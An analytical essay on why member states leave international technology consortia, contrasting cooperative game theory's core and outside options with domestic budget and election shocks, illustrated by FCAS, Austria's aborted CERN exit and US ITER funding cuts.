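# Why members leave international technology consortia: better outside options or domestic political shocks

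## What withdrawal from a consortium is and what the core says about it

An international technology consortium is a project that several states fund and govern together under an agreement, usually because it costs more than any of them would pay alone. Examples include CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and projects to build telescopes, fusion reactors and military aircraft. Members sometimes leave, threaten to leave, or stop paying, for which there are two main explanations. The first, from cooperative game theory (the mathematical study of what groups can gain by acting together), is that a state leaves when it can do better alone or in a smaller group. The second is that a state leaves because of domestic events, such as budget crises, elections and changes of minister, that may have little to do with the project.

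A recent case shows how hard it can be to separate better outside options from domestic political change. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to scrap the combat aircraft at the centre of a €100 billion programme, which Macron had launched in 2017 with then chancellor Angela Merkel. The two countries had argued for months over specifications and control, as had their companies, Airbus for Germany and Spain and Dassault Aviation for France. Merz said that Germany did not need a jet able to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and questioned whether a new manned fighter made sense for its air force. The reported facts fit either explanation. Germany may have expected to get something closer to its needs elsewhere for less, or Merz may have wanted different things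 from Merkel.

Other cases are clearer. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) describes how Canada passed an austerity budget in the early 2010s and then left the International Exhibitions Bureau, the United Nations World Tourism Organization and the International Tropical Timber Organization. None of the three is a technology consortium, but the timing suggests a domestic cause, since Canada is unlikely to have found better alternatives to all three at once.

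### From threat to departure

In law, withdrawal is the act by which a member ends its own membership. In practice, it is part of a sequence. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* lists the steps as a threat, an announcement, a waiting period, the date on which the exit takes effect, and in some cases a return. Only the fourth counts as withdrawal here. Suspension differs because the other members remove the state.

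States do not carry out most of their threats to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share not carried out at about 90 per cent, and they count only 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025), who studied regional organisations since 1945, found more than 120 threats and over 50 exits, a much higher ratio of exits to threats. The two counts cover different organisations, some states may leave without any recorded threat, and the number of threats depends on how casual a remark researchers count as one. Even so, the gap is wide enough that neither figure should be taken as the general rate at which states carry out threats.

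Governments can also reverse an announced withdrawal. In 2018 the United States declared that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It rescinded the decision before the waiting period ended, after negotiating lower costs for itself, particularly in comparison with China. It also rescinded an announced exit from the World Health Organization, but has since left that body. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that do withdraw later return.

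The waiting period varies with the agreement. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), no member could give notice in the first seven years. Since then, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, so a letter sent in March 2027 would end membership on 31 December 2028. Stricter rules apply to ITER, the fusion reactor that the European Atomic Energy Community, China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States agreed in 2006 to build. According to the text on EUR-Lex, no party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for ten years, and the host party cannot withdraw at all. A party that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating, its share of the decommissioning cost. Such terms make leaving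 less attractive but don't increase the benefits of membership.

A member can also pull back without leaving. CERN's members choose which programmes of activity they take part in and pay only for those, as long as they stay in at least one of the basic ones. The CERN Council, on which every member has one vote, can also adjust a state's contribution for special circumstances by a two-thirds majority. A reduced contribution is lawful and leaves the state a member in good standing, but non-payment is a breach. A member loses its vote once its arrears exceed what it owes for the current and preceding years combined, and the Council can end its membership, also by a two-thirds majority. However, the Council may let a state in arrears keep voting if it accepts that circumstances outside the state's control prevented payment. The drafters evidently thought that some members would fall behind for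 reasons unrelated to any wish to leave.

These distinctions affect what an event can be taken as evidence of. A state may threaten to leave as a negotiating move, with no intention of going, so counting threats as withdrawals greatly overstates the number of departures and tends to exaggerate the role of bargaining. Counting only completed withdrawals makes outside options look less important than they are, because it leaves out every case like the postal one, where a state used a credible alternative to get better terms and stayed. Non-payment is ambiguous, because a government that is short of money and one that is withholding it in protest look the same in the accounts.

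Under CERN's rules, more than a year always passes between a decision to leave and the end of membership, and a government can fall in that time. An election after the notice but before the effective date cannot have caused the notice, although it may explain why nobody revoked it. The count of 387 withdrawals includes only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Joint aircraft programmes often have no such secretariat, and the Franco-German fighter in any case ended by joint decision, with no formal notice from either side.

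### Coalition value, blocking and the core

Cooperative game theory offers a test of the claim that members leave for something better. Let N be the set of all members, called the grand coalition. A coalition S is any subset of N, including a single state. Its coalition value, v(S), is the total net benefit its members can secure without the others. For a laboratory, this would include scientific results, contracts for national firms and trained engineers, minus the cost of the work. Member i's share, x(i), is the net benefit it receives under the present agreement, and x(S) is the sum of the shares of the members of S.

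A coalition can block the agreement when v(S) is greater than x(S). Its members could then leave, give each of themselves what they receive now, and still have something left over to divide. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, define it by two conditions:

x(N) = v(N)

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

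The equality means that the members divide exactly what the whole project yields. The inequality must hold for every subset of members. This makes the core more demanding than a check on whether each state gains from membership, because a state that could achieve nothing alone may still leave with a partner.

Suppose a consortium has three members, A, B and C, who together produce a net benefit of 12. On their own, A and B could produce 8, A and C could produce 7, and B and C could produce 6. A single state produces 0, meaning that it is no better off than if the project had never existed. The agreement gives A 5, B 4 and C 3.

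| Coalition | Coalition value v(S) | Combined share x(S) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A and B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| A and C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| B and C | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B alone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C alone | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every coalition receives at least its value, so the division (5, 4, 3) is in the core. The same numbers determine each member's outside option, the best result it could get outside the consortium. To draw B away, A would have to offer B at least its current 4, leaving A with at most 4 of the 8. Drawing C away would take an offer of at least 3, which would also leave A with at most 4. A now receives 5, so it stays. B could get at most 3 outside and C at most 2, one less than each receives now.

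Many other divisions would also be stable. A can receive anything from 3 to 6, B from 2 to 5 and C from 1 to 4, provided the three shares add up to 12. The division (5, 4, 3) gives every pair 1 more than it could get by leaving, and any other division gives at least one pair a smaller margin.

Suppose that some formula in the treaty produced (3, 4, 5) instead. A and B would receive 7 together and could have 8 by leaving, so they could block. The remedy is a side payment, a transfer of money, work or influence that changes how members divide the joint benefit. If C gives 1 to A, the division becomes (4, 4, 4), and A and B no longer gain by leaving. Real formulas can easily produce divisions outside the core. CERN's Council sets contributions every three years based on each member's average national income, which reasonably measures ability to pay but not what any group of members could do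 on its own.

### When a stable division exists

Sometimes no side payment will help because the core is empty, meaning that every possible division leaves some coalition able to block. In 1963, Olga Bondareva published the condition that determines whether the core is empty, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, arrived at it independently.

The condition is easiest to understand by imagining that states can belong to coalitions part-time. Each member has one unit of time and spreads all of it over the coalitions it belongs to, and a coalition that operates for a fraction λ(S) of the time produces that fraction of its value. A collection of coalitions is balanced if there are positive weights λ(S) that use up every member's time exactly, so that for each member i the weights of the coalitions containing i add up to 1. The Bondareva-Shapley theorem holds that the core is non-empty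 if and only if, for every balanced collection,

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

In words, no schedule of part-time coalitions may produce more than the grand coalition does working full-time.

With three members there are few schedules to check. If all three states work alone, they produce 0. If one pair works together and the third state stands aside, the total is 8, 7 or 6, depending on the pair. In the last schedule, all three pairs operate half the time, so each state splits its time equally between the other two, and the total is (8 + 7 + 6)/2 = 10.5. All of these totals are below 12, so the core is not empty.

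The pair values show why the half-time schedule matters. In any stable division, A and B need at least 8 between them, A and C at least 7, and B and C at least 6. Adding these up counts each state twice, so the total must be at least half of 21, or 10.5. The consortium has 12 to distribute, 1.5 more than it needs. If better outside options raised the sum of the three pair values above 24, no treaty formula or side payment could keep all three states in the consortium.

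A quicker test is whether the game is convex, meaning that a member adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Grabisch and Lorenzini note that the core of a convex game is never empty. The example fails this test because B adds 8 when it joins A alone but only 5 when it joins A and C. So a consortium can be stable even though its later members bring less than its early ones did, which is probably the usual situation in a large laboratory.

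A non-empty core guarantees only that a stable division is available. The members still have to find it and agree on it.

### What the model assumes

These calculations treat A, B and C as single actors, each with one settled view of what its share is worth. The fighter project doesn't fit that assumption well. Much of the quarrel was between Airbus and Dassault, and what suited a company need not have suited the air force that would fly the aircraft or the ministry that would pay for it. This assumption is the first point on which the domestic explanation differs. If a finance ministry and a research ministry value the same share differently, a cabinet reshuffle can make an acceptable share unacceptable even though the offers available abroad have not changed. A government that has lost interest in the project may even value its share as negative, an expense with no benefit, and then the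 0 it gets by standing alone is an improvement.

The model also assumes that members know the coalition values when they sign and that those values don't change. Grabisch and Lorenzini distinguish two ways this can fail. Members may know a value only roughly, say as a range, or the value may depend on a state of the world that nobody can foresee. There are versions of the core for games with uncertain values. This assumption, too, conflicts with the domestic explanation, since a signatory cannot know the result of an election five years away.

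Someone who blames elections and budgets for withdrawals could accept the rest of the model. The model assumes that members can transfer benefits freely, so that a single number describes what a coalition has to share. Members can transfer money fairly easily, although a parliament may refuse to approve it. It is harder to transfer design authority over an aircraft or the prestige of hosting a laboratory. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, studied the case where such transfers are impossible. Each coalition then has a set of feasible outcomes instead of a single value, and it can block a proposed outcome only if some outcome in its set is better for every member.

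Finally, v(S) is assumed not to depend on what the states outside S do. This assumption often fails for large research projects. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so a state that leaves can keep reading them as long as the others keep paying for the accelerators. Its value alone is therefore higher if the others stay together than if they leave too. ITER's members, by contrast, must license inventions made for the project to one another, royalty-free, for publicly funded fusion research. Game theorists handle this dependence with games in partition function form, in which a coalition's value depends on how the remaining players arrange themselves. In the example, A's value of 0 would be replaced by two numbers, one for the case in which B and C continue together and one for the case in which they give up.

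## The view that members leave when they can do better elsewhere

On this view, a government stays in a consortium as long as membership is worth more to it than the alternatives. That can change when other states start a rival project, or when one member has learned enough from the joint work to continue without the others. Elections and budget cuts may affect when a government leaves, but a government with no better alternative would stay, even if it complained and paid late.

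The view predicts that a state that leaves will have an alternative in mind, and that there will usually be a dispute over shares before it leaves, because the other members would rather concede something than lose a partner they need. Core analysis also gives the size of the concession.

### How better outside options change the example

In the three-member example, A, B and C divide a net benefit of 12 as (5, 4, 3), and A and B could produce v(AB) = 8 by themselves. Suppose that a cheaper manufacturing method raises v(AB) without changing the value of any other coalition. A and B can't gain by leaving while v(AB) is 9 or less, because they already receive 9 between them. If v(AB) rises to 10, they can block the agreement, because they could leave, keep their current shares and divide the extra 1.

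The consortium can survive this if C gives up at least 1. One division that works gives A 5.5, B 4.5 and C 2. A and B then receive 10 together, the same as they could get by leaving. A and C receive 7.5 against a possible 7, and B and C receive 6.5 against a possible 6. C loses a third of its benefit but has no better option, because it would get 0 alone and at most 1.5 after offering A or B enough to leave with it. An observer would see a quarrel over cost shares, probably some threats to leave, and then a revised agreement that keeps all three states in the consortium.

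If v(AB) rises to 11.5, some pair will gain by leaving no matter how the shares are revised. The schedule in which each pair works half the time now yields (11.5 + 7 + 6)/2 = 12.25, which is more than the 12 the consortium has to divide, so the core is empty. A and B together need at least 11.5 to stay, which leaves C at most 0.5. But if C gets only 0.5, A needs at least 6.5 or it will gain by leaving with C, and B needs at least 5.5 for the same reason. Those three amounts add up to 12.5, which is more than the 12 available.

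| v(AB) | Half-time total | C's possible share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 1 to 4 | (5, 4, 3) holds |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1 to 2 | Cost dispute, then new terms |
| 11 | 12 | exactly 1 | Only (6, 5, 1) holds |
| 11.5 | 12.25 | none | Break |

C's highest possible share is whatever remains after A and B have received their outside value, so it falls as v(AB) rises. Its lowest possible share stays at 1. If C received less, A and B would have more than 11 between them, so either A would have more than 6 or B more than 5, and C could gain by leaving with the other one. The consortium breaks up when C's highest possible share falls below its lowest, which happens once v(AB) exceeds 11. A rise in v(AB) from 8 to 9 therefore leaves the agreement intact, while a rise from 11 to 11.1 ends it, so a break need not come just after a large event.

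The break also reduces total output by 0.5, since A and B would produce 11.5 and C nothing. The new pair is not stable either. If A took 6 and B took 5.5, C could offer A 6.5 of the 7 that A and C can produce, and keep 0.5. So an empty core predicts that the three-member agreement will not last, but not which states will end up together. In practice, A and B would probably try to stop such offers by signing a contract with heavy penalties for leaving.

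This can happen even if outside options don't improve. With the original pair values of 8, 7 and 6, the core also becomes empty if cost overruns or delays reduce v(N) below 10.5. "Doing better elsewhere" therefore covers a state that leaves a failing project as well as one that finds a better alternative.

### When a partner is also a rival

The example does not explain why coalition values change. One reason is that partners learn from each other. In *Partners and rivals*, Tucker (1991) modelled two players, which could be firms, that could work together on an advanced technology but might also compete in it. One is stronger than the other, and its payoff is its gain from the joint work minus a loss for any improvement in its partner's relative position.

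Let x be the weaker player's capability divided by the stronger player's, with each scored from 1 to 5. A firm with a score of 2 working with a firm at 4 gives x = 0.5. The stronger player's net payoff is

y = κx − αe^x

The first term is the benefit of collaboration, which grows as the partner has more to contribute. The second is the harm from losing ground, which grows at an increasing rate as the partner approaches the stronger player's level. The coefficient α measures how much the stronger player minds losing ground. The payoff peaks at x = ln(κ/α), so a moderately weaker partner is best. A very weak partner is of little use, and a near-equal is a threat. Tucker called this the disparity principle.

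With κ = 2, the best partner has about 0.69 of the stronger player's capability when α is 1, but only about 0.29 when α is 1.5. Tucker compared α to a coefficient used by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the issue is security, and when the state's own power is declining. By that reasoning, makers of combat aircraft should be unusually wary of partners as capable as themselves.

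Tucker's second proposition, the compensation principle, is that the weaker player must accept worse terms or make a side payment to cover the stronger player's loss of position. The formula goes further and implies that the stronger player would never join without compensation, because the formula's value at the peak, κ(ln(κ/α) − 1), is negative whenever the peak falls at a ratio below 1. This result probably shouldn't be given much weight, because the capability scores are only rankings, so a score of 4 need not mean twice the capability of a score of 2.

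The three-member example also illustrates the compensation principle. Suppose that B is catching up with A by learning from it, and that A counts this as a loss of 1.5, which it would avoid by working with C alone. A's share of 5 is now worth only 3.5 to it. A and C together have 6.5, less than the 7 they could produce without B, so they would gain by leaving. If B pays A 0.5 to stay, the shares are worth 4 to A, 3.5 to B and 3 to C, and no pair gains by leaving.

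Tucker's propositions concern the terms on which partners agree to collaborate, but they also bear on projects already under way. Joint work tends to raise x, because the weaker partner gains access to designs, tools and trained engineers. Up to the peak, this makes the weaker side a better partner. Beyond the peak, the stronger side wants more compensation, while the weaker side has less reason to give it because it can now do more of the work itself. If either side can reopen the terms, the partnership is in most danger after the partners have become similar.

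Tucker tested the model on two Franco-German cases. Dassault and the German company Dornier, which differed moderately in capability, jointly produced the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack aircraft. In the mid-1980s, when the gap in capability was small, France left the talks on a European fighter and Dassault built the Rafale, while Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter. Tucker's sources include a September 1985 report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* headlined "Dassault feels strong enough on its own".

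Two cases are a weak test of the model, especially since these two differed in α as well as x. A trainer is cheaper than a front-line fighter and matters less to national defence. The fighter talks also involved five governments, while the model allows only two players. Tucker named three-way collaboration as the next step for research. Until someone extends the model that way, it can show why a partner might want to leave but not which other partner that country would choose.

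### Leaving as a bid for better terms

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that a state that leaves is usually still negotiating. The theory builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, where voice means trying to change an organisation by ordinary means such as argument, votes and backroom deals. When those fail, a dissatisfied state turns to brinkmanship and tries to convince the other members that losing it would hurt them more than adjusting the rules. A state is especially likely to do this when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, because it has more to complain about and fewer allies to vote with.

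In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO over how the allies shared costs. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the other members then moved faster on a 2014 agreement to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, and the United States stayed. The threat can at most have sped up a change the allies had already accepted in principle.

A threat to leave works only if leaving does damage. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) argues that states would not use exit as a tactic unless it harmed both sides. For the state that leaves, the harm is mostly to its reputation. Investors see it as a greater political risk, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to be elected to the United Nations Security Council. Material losses are limited on average, according to a chapter summary of *Exit from International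 Organizations*, partly because states choose to leave organisations they can replace. That finding fits the core better than the bargaining theory, because a state with a good substitute doesn't need a concession.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect declining states to leave more readily than rising ones, and the example shows why acting early could benefit them. Suppose that A and B can produce 10 together now but, because their industries are shrinking, will be able to produce only 8 in five years. Today they can insist on (5.5, 4.5, 2). In five years they will have no grounds to demand more than (5, 4, 3), which already gives them 9. If they win the new terms now, they can keep them. (5.5, 4.5, 2) will still be in the core when v(AB) falls to 8, so C will have no better alternative that it could use to win back what it gave up. A rising state has the opposite incentive. If v(AB) is going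 to rise from 8 to 10, A and B should wait and avoid long-term agreements until then.

Decline also weakens a state's voice. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* points out that where votes depend on economic weight, declining powers lose voting shares and with them some control over the institutions they created. Their threat to leave is weakening at the same time, which gives them a reason to use it while it still works.

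In core analysis, a coalition leaves to obtain v(S), and nothing after that is modelled. In the bargaining theory, a state may leave even if it has no better alternative. Suppose C leaves the original agreement. It gets 0, but the combined payoff of A and B falls from 9 to 8, so they would give up as much as 1 to have C back. If C returns with a share of 4, it has lost 3 for each year outside and gains 1 for each year afterwards, so it needs three years to make up for each year away. If A and B refuse to offer more, C has lost 3 and has shown that it needs them. No coalition could block the agreement C left, (5, 4, 3), or a new one such as (4.5, 3.5, 4), so core analysis would have predicted no withdrawal.

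US membership of UNESCO, the United Nations educational and cultural agency, is closer to this pattern. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States left in 1983 and came back in 2003, after the agency had cut its budget and changed its hiring. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. The 2003 return looks like the late success of a bid for reform, although the US government also wanted international support for the Iraq war. But each step also came under a different president from the one before, which fits the domestic explanation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas concede that exit alone rarely brings fundamental change.

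Some states leave because they prefer to be outside. Vabulas told Khan, in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (2025), that governments that carry out a threat to leave are often trying to escape accountability. Her example was Burundi, which left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began to investigate human rights abuses there. Burundi would not have stayed unless the court dropped the investigation. This fits core analysis's account of departure, with freedom from the court as the outside option.

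The bargaining theory is harder to refute than the core because any departure can be read as a bid for better terms, which succeeded if the state got them and failed if it got nothing. A fair test needs evidence of what the state demanded before it left and whether it would have stayed had the others agreed. The theory also fits better where a state can easily return. A state can rejoin UNESCO after twenty years and find much the same organisation. But a state that leaves an aircraft programme for even five years may find that the others have fixed the design and shared out the work, which makes its departure closer to final whatever it intended.

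### The end of the Franco-German fighter

In June 2026, France and Germany abandoned the combat aircraft in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain. According to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026), the stalemate between Airbus and Dassault took up nine years and €4 billion, with no agreement on who would lead the work on the fighter. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reported that the governments appointed a mediator from each country in March, but the two failed to find a solution. The head of Dassault still insisted that his company could build the aircraft alone, and opposed having the project "co-managed".

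Three states took part, but Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so the dispute had two sides. When two sides can compensate each other, a stable division exists whenever the joint project is worth at least as much as their separate alternatives combined. The three players in the example, by contrast, had a reason to split when v(AB) reached 11.5, even though they would have produced more together. So if both sides in the fighter project judged their options correctly and could compensate each other, the project ended because a French aircraft plus whatever Germany and Spain did next was worth more than one shared aircraft.

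A shared aircraft saves on development, but a single design would have made Germany pay for the nuclear role and carrier landings that Merz said it did not need. That lowers the value of the full consortium, v(N), without any improvement in outside options.

The two sides may also have been unable to compensate each other, because design authority is hard to transfer. Cash would not have given the engineers of the company that gave way the experience of leading a design. Airbus clearly cares about this. In an interview summarised in aero.de's *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber* (2026), its defence chief, Michael Schöllhorn, demanded "real technology development" in any future project and said that Airbus would not just make the fin or a wing. Tucker's model would explain Dassault's resistance in the same terms. A capable partner learns most from leading the design, so sharing that role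 would have reduced Dassault's lead more than handing over routine production. This is only a plausible reading, because no one has published capability scores for the two companies.

France and Germany kept one part of the programme, the network that links aircraft, drones and other systems. A German official described it to AFP as the "actual core" of FCAS and as a "nervous system". This is roughly what the outside-option view predicts. Two countries can fly different fighters, but a network that connects only half of an allied force's aircraft is worth much less than one that connects them all. But Rinke's report that officials wanted to spare Macron from declaring the whole project dead suggests another motive for continuing it, or at least for keeping its name.

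Germany's alternatives were taking shape before the summer. Two days after news of the split, an Airbus-led alliance of eight defence firms was ready to present its own project, Team Gen 6, according to Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026). The firms are unlikely to have arranged that in two days, so they had probably begun while the governments were still looking for a compromise. Germany could also buy more American F-35s or join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for service from 2035. In October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a part in GCAP.

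None of these is an obvious improvement on FCAS. Schöllhorn said that the GCAP aircraft would weigh 60 tonnes at take-off, making it more of a bomber, whereas the German air force wants to win control of the air. He also saw no willingness in Germany to build a fighter alone or with only one partner. Airbus sources named Sweden as a possible partner besides Spain. ntv's *Bericht* (2026), published the same day as aero.de's summary, carried a report that Airbus was considering talks with the British company BAE Systems, a GCAP member. It would make sense for Airbus to criticise GCAP while exploring a way in if it feared that joining late would leave it with the leftover work.

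Germany had still not chosen in November. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expected a decision by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026). He named two options, GCAP and an Airbus-led European aircraft for the early 2040s, and said that German industry could not manage such a project alone. Germany's entry could delay GCAP by more than its present members would accept. When an outside option depends on other states, its value is limited by the terms they will accept, and Britain, Italy and Japan have their own division of benefits to protect.

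Germany's delay in settling on an alternative is hard to explain if members leave for something better. A government that had given up FCAS for a particular alternative would presumably know by now which one it was. A weaker version of the view could still be right if Germany had several possible alternatives and expected at least one of them to be better than a project that was making no progress. France fits the view more easily, since the company it would rely on had said for months that it could go ahead alone.

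### Whether the companies or the states ended it

One objection is that the companies made this decision, not the states. According to the German official, Merz and Macron had concluded that "the companies will not be able to come together". Both leaders had said publicly that they wanted the project to succeed. Merz said he would "fight until the very last moment" for joint projects, and Macron said as late as April that the project was still moving forward. If they meant it, Airbus and Dassault were the players who mattered, and what France and Germany could each gain would not explain the break.

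Defenders of this view can reply that the companies' strength was itself a large part of the states' outside options. Dassault could refuse to share control because it could credibly design a fighter without Airbus, as it had done with the Rafale after 1985. Without such a company, the French government would have had to accept joint management or give up on a new aircraft of its own. Germany's position was weaker because its industry could contribute a great deal to a fighter but, according to the German defence minister, could not produce one alone. Tucker's model allows the players to be firms, so it needs no adjustment here.

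The reply has limits, because a company's outside option can differ from its government's. Dassault would need French orders to build the aircraft, so going alone suited the company only if the French state was willing to pay the development costs that FCAS was meant to spread. The government could have made its orders conditional on a compromise with Airbus. Perhaps it shared Dassault's judgement that France would do better alone, in which case the company's strength was a national outside option. Or perhaps it preferred the joint aircraft but could not make its only maker of combat jets compromise. The project would then have ended even though the states' coalition values favoured staying together.

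Germany now faces the same difficulty. Joining GCAP could give the air force a new fighter several years earlier than an Airbus-led project would, but leave German engineers with less of the design work. Aviation Week's *German Airbus Workers Reject GCAP Membership* (2026) reports that Airbus workers in Germany have "firmly rejected" joining. Pistorius has said that he wants German industry to play a role in whatever replaces FCAS, so the industry's objections will affect what GCAP is worth to the government, even if the aircraft would suit the air force.

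## The view that members leave because of budgets, elections and new priorities

On this view, governments often leave a consortium because cutting their contribution helps with a problem at home, even if the consortium's terms are fair and its work is going well. A science minister may need money for new projects, party leaders in a legislature may have to reduce total spending before the holidays, or a new president may want to show voters that he is reviewing foreign commitments.

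If members leave because of budgets, elections and new priorities, the other members will get little warning, since no dispute over shares comes first, and a better offer may not keep the departing member in. That member should also cut unrelated commitments at the same time, as Canada did when it left three organisations after one austerity budget. Domestic events should also be able to reverse the decision without any change in the consortium's terms.

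### The ministry that pays the subscription

Suppose C's net benefit of 3 in the three-member example is a benefit of 8 minus a subscription of 5. Universities get trained physicists, firms get contracts, and the foreign ministry gets some goodwill. The science ministry pays the whole 5 but may care about only 4 of the 8. It would then be better off by 1 if the country left, while the country as a whole would lose 3 and has no better offer elsewhere.

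Austria's attempt to leave CERN fits this view fairly well. On 7 May 2009 the science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that Austria would give up its membership, held since 1959. According to AFP's *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009), the subscription of €20 million a year took 70 per cent of Austria's budget for taking part in international institutes, and Hahn thought the money would do more good in other European projects. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) puts the subscription at €16 million, and a ministry spokesman described the 70 per cent as a share of funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences. Either figure left €7 million to €9 million for everything else on that budget line, an amount the ministry could have more than tripled without CERN.

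Austria planned to spend the money on research grants and five smaller projects: the European Southern Observatory and its planned giant telescope, an X-ray laser in Hamburg, an accelerator centre in Darmstadt, and two research networks, one for language resources and one for biological samples. Hahn said that Austria's role at CERN was rather limited. He wanted Austrian researchers to be active in many fields, and he probably thought that five memberships for the price of one would serve that aim better.

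CERN had done little to prompt Austria's decision to leave. Its new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, had broken down in September 2008 but was due to restart within months, and the laboratory's director general said this was possibly the best time ever to be a member. Austrian physicists learned of the decision only after it was made. Banks (2009), in *Austrian physicists protest at CERN pull-out*, quoted Christian Fabjan, who directed the Institute for High Energy Physics in Vienna, as saying the ministry had acted "without any consultation".

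The ministry doesn't seem to have been bargaining either. The spokesman said talks with CERN would only be about limiting the damage, for instance by arranging scholarships for Austrian doctoral students, although Fabjan hoped for a compromise with concessions from both sides. Austria could have asked CERN's Council to reduce its contribution, and a state threatening to leave as a tactic would presumably have done so.

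Hahn's plan to leave CERN lasted eleven days. Leaving required a unanimous cabinet vote, and Hahn's party governed in coalition with the Social Democrats. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, a Social Democrat, said that his party's ministers would not vote for the plan. "If an agreement can't be reached, things stay as they are," he said. *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks 2009) reports that a petition against leaving had by then collected more than 32,000 signatures, though Austria had only about 170 particle physicists. Fabjan thought that Faymann had cared most about Austria's standing as an international partner. CERN's terms, including the subscription, had not changed.

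Hahn blamed a squeezed budget, which is hard to accept as it stands. Austria's science budget rose by 15 per cent that year, and CERN cost about 0.5 per cent of it. If the subscription was €20 million, the whole budget was around €4 billion and had grown by around €520 million. About 4 per cent of that increase would have paid for everything Hahn wanted to do with the CERN money. The case is therefore poor evidence that budget crises cause withdrawals. It is better evidence that a government can limit spending on foreign subscriptions while its budget is growing, and then behave as if it were short of money. If Hahn set that limit, the cause was his preference for many small memberships over one large one.

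Outside options could also explain part of this case. Hahn named the alternatives he preferred, several of which were still being planned or built, so Austria's choices had recently improved. He also pointed out that some 30 states already worked with CERN without being members, and he described the withdrawal as a "pause" that might lead to a new kind of cooperation. A state that expects to keep much of the benefit without paying has a good outside option. But this argument doesn't explain why joining the new projects meant leaving CERN, since Austria could afford both. That choice came from how Austria had divided its budget.

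Britain's research council, by contrast, had a real shortage of money. The Science and Technology Facilities Council took over public funding for particle physics and astronomy in mid-2007 and was in crisis by the end of the year. Carroll reported in *UK Physics Investment Decimated* that the council would leave the Gemini telescopes, a seven-nation partnership with twin instruments in Hawaii and Chile. It would also pull out of plans for the International Linear Collider, which physicists hoped would be their next flagship machine, and stop funding high-energy gamma-ray astronomy and ground-based research on how the Sun affects the Earth. The council was also reconsidering its spending on gravitational waves and dark matter. Outside options are unlikely to have improved in all of these fields within the same few months.

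The collider may be an exception. Britain was leaving only a plan, since no consortium had yet agreed to build it. The council's stated reason also concerned the project itself, as it saw no "practicable path" to building the collider on a reasonable timescale. Nobody has built it since, so the council may have been right about its prospects. That reasoning couldn't apply to Gemini, whose telescopes were already working. The shortage of money seems to fully explain the decision to leave Gemini. Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) reported that funding for Gemini later turned up and Britain stayed in.

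### A budget fight about something else

In 2007, the appropriations committees of both houses of the US Congress approved the full $160 million that the Department of Energy was due to contribute to ITER in fiscal year 2008. By the end of December, Congress had cut all but $10 million of it. According to Physics Today, President George W. Bush had set spending caps, and congressional leaders who had to trim their bills to fit retaliated by cutting the increases for basic research in his American Competitiveness Initiative. Within the Department of Energy, the cuts fell disproportionately on particle physics and ITER, which kept its $10 million only because of an oversight. The same deal reduced the American contribution to research on the linear collider from an expected $60 million to $15 million.

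No one in Congress had objected to ITER. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, called the cut "a bizarre act" and argued that it didn't reflect what Congress wanted, because members had never voted on the department's budget separately. The department insisted its commitment to ITER was unwavering.

This is the clearest case for the domestic view. The same legislature endorsed the contribution and removed it within months, and nothing about ITER's value to the United States is known to have changed in between. The United States did not demand better terms, and there was no rival project. But it remained a member throughout, so this is a case of non-payment rather than withdrawal. The ten-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal was still in force.

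ITER's director general said that the missing payment would cause only a minimal delay. His predecessor, Robert Aymar, by then the head of CERN, thought the damage to American credibility would be harder to repair and that the United States might lose its chance to host the linear collider as a result. He wanted pledges that could survive elections and sudden changes of policy. The United States has difficulty making such pledges because one Congress cannot oblige the next to provide money.

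Long projects face this risk many times. The members signed the ITER agreement in 2006. They do not expect full operation before 2039 (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts*). Congress will vote on the American contribution about 30 times in that period. Even if the chance of an accident like the one in 2007 were only 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 budgets would be about 45 per cent.

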